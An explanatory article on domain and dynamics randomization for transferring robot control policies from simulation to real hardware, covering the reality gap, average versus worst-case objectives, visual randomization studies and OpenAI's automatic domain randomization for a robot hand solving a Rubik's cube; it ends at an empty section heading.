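# Domain and dynamics randomization for robust transfer from simulation to real robots

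## Why policies trained in simulation fail on real robots, and what randomization does about it

Domain randomization is a way of training a robot's controller in simulation so that it still works on the physical robot. The controller trains in many versions of the simulator, with friction, masses, motor delays or the look of the scene drawn at random, usually anew for each practice run. A controller that works in all of these versions has a fair chance of working on the real robot, which engineers hope will behave like another version of the simulator.

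### Policies, returns and simulators

Roboticists call such a controller a policy. It is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes in sensor readings and puts out an action, say a target angle for each joint, many times a second. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit or a fall. At each step of the episode a formula written by the engineer produces a number, the reward. For a walking robot this might be forward speed minus a penalty for wasted energy. The return adds up the rewards of the whole episode, often counting later ones a little less:

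$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

Here T is the number of steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Starting positions and sensor noise vary, so two episodes with the same policy rarely give the same return. The goal is therefore to maximize the expected return J(π), the average over many episodes with policy π.

Reinforcement learning raises that average by trial and error. Yonghyeon Lee (2026) derives the simplest version in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes in which the policy picks its actions partly at random. It then shifts the network's weights so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and those followed by a low return become less probable, discards the batch, and runs a new one. The algorithm needs no equations of motion and does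 not determine why an action led to a high return.

Training a policy by trial and error takes millions of samples, according to *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), an OpenAI paper on a five-fingered robot hand. The team's 384 worker machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour, which no physical hand could match. A real robot also wears out, and someone has to reset it after each attempt. A half-trained policy trying random actions can also damage the robot or whatever is near it.

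### The reality gap

A simulator is a stack of approximations, and policies that do well in it often do badly on hardware. The usual name for the mismatch between a simulator and the real system, and for the loss of performance it causes, is the reality gap. (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, keep the term for the mismatch and call the loss a "performance gap".)

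Some of the mismatch comes from wrong values for simulator parameters such as mass, friction and delay, which engineers can only estimate. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of friction set too low, which leads the policy to learn motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Other errors are structural, meaning that no parameter setting would reproduce the real effect. For example, OpenAI's simulated hand applied torque directly to the joints, while tendons pull the fingers of the real one. Battery voltage also drops under load, which reduces motor torque, and simulators rarely include this effect, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

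How much simulation errors matter depends on the task. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering. The robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and reported that it worked on a real robot without any changes. Floors are easy to simulate because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". To simulate hammering, the simulator has to model the forces and friction between hand and handle accurately, and a slightly wrong value can produce a technique that works only in the simulator.

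### How a policy comes to exploit a simulator's errors

A small error in the simulator can cause a large loss of performance on the robot, because training maximizes return and will reinforce exploiting a bug as readily as a real skill if both earn the same reward. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents a simulated can whose speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step while no part of the robot touches it. That paper audits tests of finished policies, so no policy had been trained on the glitch. But if a learner were rewarded for moving the can far, training would reinforce whatever actions set off the glitch.

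One of the clearest documented cases dates from 1995. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a careful simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They ran it with no noise, with the noise measured on the real robot, and with double that noise. In the noiseless version, one controller for avoiding obstacles always turned through exactly ninety degrees and so circled the room forever. The real Khepera never turns through exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this circuit and ran into things, because the controller didn't use the sensors on one side.

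Too much simulated noise also hurt transfer. One controller for driving towards a lamp used two light sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both readings fell just below the level needed to drive it forward. In the double-noise simulator, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings over that level, and the robot advanced. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Across five lamp-seeking controllers per noise level, the match between simulation and reality scored 7.8 out of 10 with realistic noise, 5.6 with none and 5.4 with double. The three researchers judged the match by eye, so the individual failures are better evidence than the averages.

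Making a simulator more accurate improves transfer less reliably than one might expect. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied neural networks that replace the physics simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh started with a released network that had yielded walking policies and trained 18 copies of it further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. The test was sim-to-sim, with a second simulator in place of the real robot, and the finding may not carry over to ordinary physics engines. Still, it fits the older cases, where the harm depended less on the average size of the error than on whether a policy could exploit it.

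### Doing well on average, or in the worst case

Randomization lowers the average return of policies that exploit a particular simulator setting. For example, a gait that depends on one exact value of friction gets a high return in one version of the simulator but a low return in most others.

Formally, let ξ stand for the list of simulator parameters and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π in the simulator with those parameters. The engineer chooses a randomization distribution p, from which the training program draws ξ. Muratore and colleagues state the goal as

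$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,]$$

or in words: find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over simulators drawn from p. In practice the program draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, runs the episode, and updates the policy as it would have done anyway.

There is an older and more pessimistic way to ask for robustness. Take the training range Ξ, the set of all parameter values that p can produce, and look only at the most harmful member:

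$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; J(\pi,\xi)$$

The minimum can also be taken over disturbances, such as shoves. Adversarial training approximates this minimum by training an opponent to apply the disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robust reinforcement learning, describes this setup as a two-player zero-sum game.

A made-up example shows how far the two objectives can diverge. A walking robot will meet either a rough floor or a slippery one, with equal probability. It has three gaits to choose from, with these returns:

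| Gait | Rough floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test the floor, then choose | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |

With the third gait, the robot loses one point by taking a careful first step to test the floor, then walks fast if the floor is rough and cautiously if it is slippery. Only a policy with memory can do this, because it has to remember the result of the test.

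Without memory, the fast gait is best under the average objective (6 against 5 for the cautious gait), even though it does badly on half the floors. The cautious gait is best under the worst-case objective. With memory, the testing gait has the highest average, 6.5, but the cautious gait still has the best worst-case score, 5 against 4 for the testing gait. A robot that knew the floor in advance would average 7.5. Testing provides part of the benefit of knowing the floor but lowers the score by one point.

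Unlike the worst case, the average also depends on how likely each type of floor is. If more than five floors in eight are slippery, a policy without memory does better with the cautious gait. For a policy with memory, testing the floor is the best choice only when the share of slippery floors is between one third and four fifths. Outside that range, the floor type is nearly certain beforehand, so the test is a waste. Whoever chooses p therefore also chooses the gait, perhaps without noticing.

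The table gives no returns for ice, and a first step that distinguishes rough ground from slippery ground may give a reading on ice that resembles neither. The worst-case objective offers no protection, since it covers only the members of Ξ, which does not include ice. Yonghyeon Lee writes that randomization can help when the real system falls within, or near, the variations represented in training. The same limits apply to any effect for which the simulator has no parameter.

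*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method outside robotics, states that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. In an extreme version of the floor example, every gait falls on ice and scores minus 10, while standing still scores 0 on every floor. If the training range includes ice, the worst-case objective selects a policy that never walks.

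### What to vary, and when

Randomizing the physics (dynamics randomization) and randomizing what the camera sees (visual randomization) address different errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that visual randomization alone cannot fix a mismatch in the dynamics. OpenAI's robot hand needed both, applied to separate networks. One network, trained on images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located the object in camera images. The other, trained with random masses and friction, moved the fingers.

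A second choice is how long each random value lasts. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) drew masses and damping once per episode, but redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. *CrossBFM* (2026) does something similar for humanoid robots. Its simulator randomizes the pelvis mass (by up to 3 kg either way), motor strength and foot friction at startup, then shoves the robot every one to three seconds and adds noise to its sensor readings. A policy with memory can adjust to a fixed mass because the mass consistently affects how the robot moves, but it can only tolerate noise drawn independently at each step, since past noise doesn't help predict the next.

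The most common practice is to draw the physics parameters once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues remark that this lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. There is a practical reason for it. Changing the sizes of stacked cubes in the middle of an episode makes them overlap or separate, and the simulator then produces motion that has no physical cause.

### From evolved controllers to humanoids

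A more principled argument for varying the simulation between episodes comes from evolutionary robotics in the 1990s, which developed controllers by repeatedly testing a population of small neural networks and copying the better ones with random changes. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded from the failed lamp-seeker that controllers will evolve to rely on noise that is present in every trial, so the simulator itself has to change from trial to trial.

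Jakobi's method starts from the few interactions between robot and world that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The simulator models these roughly and varies them slightly between trials, by about as much as the model might be wrong. It varies everything else so widely that no controller relying on it can score well consistently. Jakobi hypothesizes that if controllers still evolve to succeed reliably in such simulators, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are". But Jakobi concedes that with too much variation, reliable controllers never evolve.

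In one test, a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator, some 300 lines of code, had no junction and instead moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into another. It randomized the sensor readings wherever this differed from a real T-junction. About four hours of computing replaced more than 17 months of real trials. The evolved controller then succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than the simulated ones, which ranged from 13 to 23 cm.

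Muratore and colleagues distinguish recent work from early work by whether the method changes the simulator's parameters directly, as recent methods do. This distinction fits the 1995 experiments, which only added noise, but it fits Jakobi's 1997 work less well, because he resampled corridor widths and sensor constants for every trial.

Randomization came back between 2016 and 2018, when deep reinforcement learning urgently needed simulated data. Peng and colleagues credit Sadeghi and Levine with flying a quadrotor after training only on rendered scenes, Tobin and colleagues with training object detectors the same way, and Antonova and colleagues with randomizing friction and delay for a robot that pivots objects in its gripper. Peng and colleagues then applied randomization to a robot arm that pushes objects, and OpenAI applied it to a robot hand.

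By 2026, domain randomization is routine. Aljalbout and colleagues count it among the most widely used ways to overcome the reality gap. *Push the Limit* (2026), on a sprinting full-size humanoid, describes its "standard domain randomization" of friction, actuators and mass in one sentence, then reports zero-shot transfer, which means running the policy on the real robot with no further training. Researchers still rely a good deal on failures of real robots to decide what to randomize. *HuMBLE* (2026), whose robots include the humanoid Atlas, also aims for zero-shot transfer. It added random terrain roughness after stiff ankles, which were harmless in simulation, led to frequent stumbling in the real world.

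## Randomized images: from locating blocks to camera-driven robots

Images are the easiest part of a simulation to randomize because a scene's appearance seldom changes what the robot should do. A block's colour or pattern doesn't affect its position, so an engineer can vary colours and lighting far beyond realistic ranges without making the task impossible. Friction and mass can't be varied as freely because each value may require a different motion.

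### Blocks and hallways, 2016–2017

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate a geometric block on a table from a single webcam image. The training images came from a physics engine's built-in renderer and were deliberately crude. Each surface, including the floor and the robot, had a random plain colour, two-colour gradient or checkerboard pattern. For every image, the program also randomized the lights and object positions and added up to ten distractors, objects the network had to ignore. It shifted the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about six degrees) and changed its field of view by up to 5%. The target's colour was random too, so the network could recognize it only by shape and size.

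The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images of eight different blocks, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so a good part of the reality gap remained. The accuracy was still enough for grasping. Using two of the most accurate detectors and an ordinary motion planner, a Fetch robot picked up the right block in 38 of 40 trials, some of them in heavy clutter.

The team then removed one kind of variation at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while the error for a block on its own barely changed (1.3 to 1.5 cm). A fixed camera raised the error for a lone block to 2.0 cm, and leaving out image noise made almost no difference. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 textures, and 10,000 images with 1,000 textures did about as well as a total of only 1,000 images. With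 enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one already trained on real photographs, which Tobin and colleagues had expected to need.

A few months earlier, Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had trained a small drone to fly through corridors using one camera, without training on any real images. Their network divides the camera image into 41 by 41 cells and predicts how well the drone would avoid obstacles if it flew towards each one, and the drone heads for the best cell. They trained the network in nine simulated hallways with random wall textures, lights and furniture. In one university building, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or about 27 metres per collision. In another, with narrower and glossier corridors, it flew about 14 metres per collision.

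The weaker network that Sadeghi and Levine flew for comparison had also trained on randomized images, so these flights don't measure what randomization contributed. They measured that on a simpler task, marking the obstacle-free parts of 620 real hallway images. Training in nine simulated hallways with random textures and lighting gave better results than training in the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also gave better results than training in a realistic 3D reconstruction of a hallway from one of the test buildings, but the reconstruction included only that one hallway, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of layout variety.

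On one flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The simulated hallways had no reflective glass doors, and randomizing wall textures does not create reflections.

### The same network with and without randomization

The cleanest measurement of visual randomization comes from OpenAI's robot hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network to estimate the position of a Rubik's cube, its orientation and the angle of its top face from three camera images. They trained it with and without randomization and measured the errors on simulated and real images, keeping the best of three training runs each time:

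| Training | Tested on | Orientation error | Position error | Top-face error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without randomization | Simulated images | 3.95° | 2.97 mm | 8.56° |
| Without randomization | Real images | 128.83° | 69.40 mm | 85.33° |
| With randomization | Simulated images | 6.52° | 2.63 mm | 11.95° |
| With randomization | Real images | 7.81° | 6.47 mm | 15.92° |

A random guess would be wrong by about 126 degrees on average for orientation and 90 degrees for the top-face angle. The network trained without randomization therefore did no better than guessing on real images, even though its angle errors in simulation were the lowest in the table.

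Why does randomization raise the angle errors in simulation? With a single fixed look, a network can use any regularity of the renderer, such as the exact shade of a sticker or the brightness of a face at a given tilt. These cues are precise in simulation and fail under a real lamp and a real camera sensor. Randomization makes them unreliable during training, which pushes the network towards cues that survive, such as the edges of the cube, at some cost in precision. The simulated test probably also gets harder, since randomized images can be dim, tinted or grainy. (The simulated position error did not rise, so the trade isn't universal.)

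Randomizing colour required more care with the cube than with the blocks, because sticker colours identify the cube's faces. OpenAI's program shifted hue only within a set radius. It also varied glossiness, contrast, lights and camera position.

The same pattern appeared when OpenAI widened the training range with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which enlarges the range as the network improves. From the narrowest range to the widest, the orientation error rose from 5.02 to 15.76 degrees on simulated images but fell from 8.93 to 7.48 degrees on real ones. The network with the widest range also trained for 75 hours, compared with 21 for the narrowest, so some of the gain on real images may come from longer training. Choosing the network with the lowest orientation error on simulated images would have meant choosing the worst one for real images, both here and in the table above.

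### Camera position against appearance

By 2026 researchers were asking which variations are worth the trouble for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot to find out. They trained the model OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, and then ran it zero-shot while changing the tablecloth, the lights, the objects, their positions and the clutter around them. The table gives real success rates for different choices of what to randomize, with a plain average over the five tasks:

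| Randomized in training | Average of five tasks | Pressing a bell | Hitting a block with a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Distractors | 8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Lighting | 13% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| Background textures | 15% | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| Camera position | 21% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Table height | 27% | 36.9% | 6.5% |
| Table height, camera position, background | 34% | 47.7% | 8.5% |
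| All five | 38% | 49.7% | 11.5% |

Randomizing table height and camera position helped most. Both change where objects appear in the image and how far the arm has to reach for them. If they never vary, the model can learn a fixed link between a spot in the image and a position of the arm, and every reach would then fail if the real camera were mounted a few centimetres off. Jin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that spatial variation strengthens the coupling between perception and movement. Randomizing textures and lighting helped further, but even with everything randomized the robot failed more often than it succeeded, and it almost always failed with the hammer.

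Other 2026 results only partly agree. *AffordSim* (2026) tested several models on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. For the strongest model, removing variation in object position cut success from 50% to 10%, while removing lighting variation cut it to 40%. With ten trials per setting, the drop from 50% to 40% is a single trial. By contrast, *VLK* (2026) found that lighting variation helped a walking humanoid much more than camera variation did. Success was 41% with no visual randomization, 48% with camera variation, 87% with lighting variation and 90% with both.

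The *VLK* comparison took place in a simulator, with lights and camera deliberately disturbed. Randomizing a factor helps more when the test disturbs that factor more strongly, and here the lighting changes were presumably harsher than the camera changes. This may also explain why distractors mattered so much for Tobin and colleagues, who scored cluttered scenes separately, and so little for Jin and colleagues, who report an average over many conditions. A ranking of factors found on one robot is therefore hard to apply to another, although Jin and colleagues base theirs on by far the most real trials.

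They also compared drawing the random values once per episode with redrawing them every frame. Averaged over the five tasks, redrawing the camera position raised real-world success from 21% to 27%, and redrawing the background raised it from 15% to 21%. Redrawing the lighting raised it by less than one percentage point. Table height and distractors stayed fixed within an episode, since moving the table halfway through a reach would disrupt the task.

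This differs from the usual practice for physics, where mass or friction stays constant within an episode, which lets a policy with memory adapt to it. A wall's colour gives the policy nothing useful to adapt to, and OpenVLA-OFT chooses its movements from the current image anyway. Jin and colleagues think that constant change directs the model's attention to the objects that matter. It may also help simply by providing more backgrounds. With one draw per episode, 100 demonstrations contain only 100 backgrounds per task, well below the 1,000 textures that the block detector needed.

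### Lighting maps, textures and realism

Recent systems have replaced checkerboards with large libraries of materials and lighting maps, which are panoramic images that light a simulated scene from all sides. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, used 5,233 lighting maps to train a humanoid to open doors that it sees only through colour cameras. They compared several levels of variety, probably in simulation, on three kinds of door. Average success was 12% with no visual randomization, 68% with random plain colours and lighting maps, 78% with a tenth of the textures added and 84% with all of them. With all the textures but no lighting maps, it was 69%. Most of the benefit came from the first, crude variations. On real doors that were not used in training, the robot succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% when experts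 controlled it remotely and 60% when beginners did.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, drew from 920 lighting maps and 957 textures, and moved the two fixed cameras by up to 5 cm. Their robot arm learned three assembly tasks, with these success rates for the camera-driven policy:

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
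|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 84% | 15% |

The peg and leg tasks went better on the real robot than in simulation, possibly because the simulated images were harder, as with the cube network, though Yin and colleagues did not test that explanation. The drawer task failed because the robot has to flip the drawer over, and small errors in how the simulator models the arm's control were enough to ruin the movement. Varying the images more would not fix those errors. Yin and colleagues also found that going from 10,000 to 80,000 simulated demonstrations hardly changed success in simulation but improved it considerably on the real robot. They did not train a version without the lighting maps and textures, so it is unclear how much those contributed to the result.

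Newer evidence favours combining random variety with realism, although variety worked better than realism for the drone. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found that high-quality material textures gave much lower errors in locating a real cube than procedurally generated ones. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic rendering raised real-world success on all five tasks. They saw little further gain once they had switched on ray tracing, which computes how light travels through the scene.

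*RoboRender* (2026) argues that standard randomized frames are visually incoherent and still don't look like real materials and light. It instead uses a generative model to turn simulated video into photorealistic video while keeping the geometry of the scene. Another option is to add some real data. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) combined 45,225 simulated images with 4,556 real ones and classified real indoor scenes with almost 91% accuracy, well above what either set gave alone.

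Training on real images does not guarantee robustness, however, because a small real dataset contains only the few scene appearances that someone recorded. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to handle soft objects such as plastic bags on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, varying the images in ways that imitate a camera's processing. The policies succeeded in 91% of real attempts on average. When the team changed the scene's appearance in a silk-grasping task, the simulation-trained policy still succeeded every time, while the success rates of policies trained on real data fell to between 9% and 70%.

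### When visual variety disrupts learning

Randomization makes training harder, especially when a policy learns from images by trial and error. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* by varying only the background colour of a simple game in which a cart balances a pole. With colours drawn from one eighth of the full range, the policy learned more slowly than with a white background. With half the range, it also ended up performing worse. In a car-racing game with every colour allowed, the policy failed to learn at all.

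The trained pole-balancing policy also scored well on some background colours and badly on others, although background colour is irrelevant to balancing the pole. Slaoui and colleagues examined the network and found that it represented the same situation differently when the colour changed. In effect, it had learned several policies, each for a different group of colours and from only part of the training experience.

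Their remedy is to train on one fixed look and add a penalty. For each image s, the program makes a recoloured copy φ(s) and passes both through the network. It then compares the outputs f of the last hidden layer, the stage just before the network chooses an action. The quantity that training minimizes becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\| f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \|^2$$

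θ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the usual loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the second is the average squared difference between the two internal representations, weighted by λ. The first term trains the policy on one visual appearance of the game, while the second trains the network to represent the same situation in the same way when its appearance changes.

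A bound on the return motivates the penalty. Let K be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities per unit of change in the image, over all pairs of looks. If no single reward is larger than r_max in size, the expected returns J₁ and J₂ under two looks satisfy

$$|J_1 - J_2| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \| \phi_1 - \phi_2 \|$$

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two versions of any image. A smaller K therefore means more even performance. The bound is loose, though. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the returns can never differ by more than 200 times r_max in any case, and the formula improves on that only if K times the image difference is below 0.01. It supports the direction of the method and does not predict scores.

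With the penalty, the policy for the pole task learned about as fast as one trained only on a white background, however wide the range of colours, and it scored consistently across them. In the racing game, the policy learned to drive and kept driving when the background changed, and a larger λ gave better scores on new colours. Both tests were games, with no real robot, and the recoloured copies came from the same range as the test colours. The method also works only when the recoloured image requires the same action as the original, so it doesn't carry over to changes in friction or mass, or to a shifted table.

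Most of the systems in this section instead get around the problem by first training the network that receives randomized images on correct answers, rather than by trial and error. The block detector and OpenAI's cube network learned from images that the simulator labelled with the right answers. Xue and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each trained a policy that received exact object positions from the simulator, then trained a second, camera-driven policy to imitate the first while the scene's appearance varied.

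Trial and error with randomized scenes can still work for a policy that already has some skill. Xue and colleagues trained their camera-driven policy further in this way, with a reward mainly for success. The policy learned to keep the object it was handling in view, which the policy it had imitated never demonstrated. Jin and colleagues started from a model that had learned from demonstrations in an unvaried simulator and succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Reinforcement learning raised this to 33.4% in the same unvaried simulator and to 42.8% with randomization.

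A policy trained by imitation can perform much worse than the one it copies. In simulation, the peg-inserting policy of Yin and colleagues succeeded 95% of the time when given exact positions, but its camera-driven copy succeeded only 55% of the time.

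## A robot hand and a Rubik's cube: randomization ranges that widen automatically

Engineers have to choose ranges for friction and mass more carefully than ranges for wall colours. With three or four parameters, an engineer can try several ranges and see which work on the robot. OpenAI's robot hand had far more parameters, and the team spent months tuning their ranges manually before automating the process.

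### The block-turning hand of 2018

The hand is a commercial model, the Shadow Dexterous Hand. A block lies on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the program sets a new target. A trial's score is the number of targets reached in a row. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets.

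Andrychowicz and colleagues first calibrated the simulator against the real hand, then chose ranges by hand, many of them centred on the calibrated values:

| Parameter | Range, as a share of the nominal value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Joint damping | 30% to 300% |
| Motor gain | 75% to 150% |

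The team added several effects that the physics engine left out, including slack in the motors, delayed actions and tracking markers that vanish for a moment. They also applied small random forces to the block to account for whatever else was missing.

On the real hand, a policy trained with all of this reached a median of 13 targets over ten trials. The median fell to 2 without the physics ranges, to 2 without the added effects and to 0 without any randomization. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience (50 hours of computing) to reach a level that took 3 years (1.5 hours) without it.

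This made tuning slow, because a poor choice of ranges might become apparent only after long training and real trials. The hand broke often, and repairs tended to change it. The engineers also had to think of every relevant effect in advance. When they replaced the block with a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be partly because they had not randomized any parameters related to rolling.

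### How ADR moves the ends of a range

With ADR, which Akkaya and colleagues introduced in 2019, engineers still choose which parameters to vary, but the training program sets the ranges. Training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parameter at random, say friction, and one end of its current range. It fixes friction at that end and draws all the other parameters from their ranges.
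2. It runs the current policy in this simulator and adds the number of targets reached to a list for that end of the range.
3. When the list holds 240 results, the program averages them and empties the list. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the end outward by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inward by 0.02. Otherwise the end stays where it is.

About half of all episodes are tests of this kind. In the rest, the program draws every parameter from its range. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.

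The step of 0.02 is in internal units. The program sets the size of the Rubik's cube by multiplying its nominal size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, where λ is the number that ADR adjusts, so one step changes a 57 mm cube by about 0.17 mm. By the end of training, the size ranged from 49 to 66 mm, about 50 steps in each direction. At 240 tests per step, reaching each end of the range took at least 12,000 test episodes, and the program was adjusting dozens of parameters.

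Testing at the ends of a range makes sense if extreme values are the hardest. A policy that still reaches 20 targets at the lowest friction is probably ready for slightly lower friction. If the range widens too far, the lower performance threshold can narrow it again.

After the initial calibration, ADR uses no measurements from the real robot. It widens a range as long as the policy performs well enough, whether or not the values are realistic. The range for gravity ended up at 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although gravity in the laboratory is always about 9.8.

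### Measuring how wide the ranges are

OpenAI summarizes the width of all the ranges in one number, the entropy. If parameter i ranges from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$ and there are d parameters, the entropy is

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

or the average natural logarithm of the widths, in units of nats per dimension. Take two parameters whose ranges have widths of 0.40 and 0.80:

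$$H = \frac{\ln 0.40 + \ln 0.80}{2} = \frac{-0.916 - 0.223}{2} \approx -0.570$$

If ADR moves one end of the first range outward by 0.02, its width becomes 0.42:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.42 + \ln 0.80}{2} = \frac{-0.868 - 0.223}{2} \approx -0.545$$

The same step on the second range would raise the entropy only to −0.557, because 0.02 is a smaller fraction of 0.80.

Differences in entropy are easier to interpret than the values themselves. If one set of ranges has an entropy higher by ΔH, its ranges are $e^{\Delta H}$ times as wide on geometric average, so a difference of 0.69 means they are twice as wide. The measure doesn't reflect how much each parameter matters, so doubling the range of an irrelevant parameter raises the entropy as much as doubling the range of friction.

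### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues ran each policy ten times on the real hand. They also tested each policy 500 times in simulation, using the ranges set by hand in 2018. The table gives the average number of targets reached:

| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
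| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | months | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | months | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run. The XL and XXL policies come from longer runs with more computing power.

After equal training time, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the large ADR policy (42.5 against 40.5 targets) but far worse on the real hand (2.7 against 13.3). It had an advantage in the simulated test, which used the same ranges it had trained on. Anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong policy, as with the cube-locating vision networks.

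The hand-set ranges were a weak baseline, though. In 2018, a policy trained with them averaged 18.8 targets, more than either the large or the XL policy. OpenAI had since modified both the hand and the simulator without retuning the ranges, and the 2018 policy averaged only 4.0 when re-run. The comparison therefore shows that ADR can replace retuning, but not that it beats freshly tuned ranges.

Only the XXL policy clearly exceeded the 2018 result, and its results varied widely. Four of its ten trials reached the limit of 50 targets, while another four ended at 13 or fewer.

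### Results with the Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts that can jam. OpenAI simulated the cube as 26 small pieces. When the pieces had perfectly sharp edges, a slightly misaligned face blocked the others, so the team bevelled the edges, as manufacturers do with real cubes. The team otherwise calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on ADR to cover the errors.

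Ordinary software works out which faces to turn, and the policy only carries out the moves. The hand turns just the top face, so it must flip the whole cube to bring a different face to the top. In every trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied the same 43-move scramble, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Scrambling the cube is about as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces. In the last row of the table, cameras measured the angles too.

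| Policy | Entropy | Average moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | at most −0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL, cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so 20% means two trials. A third trial of the XXL policy stopped at 42 moves, one short of the full scramble. The test was close to a worst case, since nearly all scrambled cubes need fewer than 26 quarter turns. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full scramble, and five of the ten trials ended after three or four moves.

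OpenAI also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy could still make several moves in each case, but the team did not measure how much its performance dropped.

Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

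### Do wider ranges explain the better transfer?

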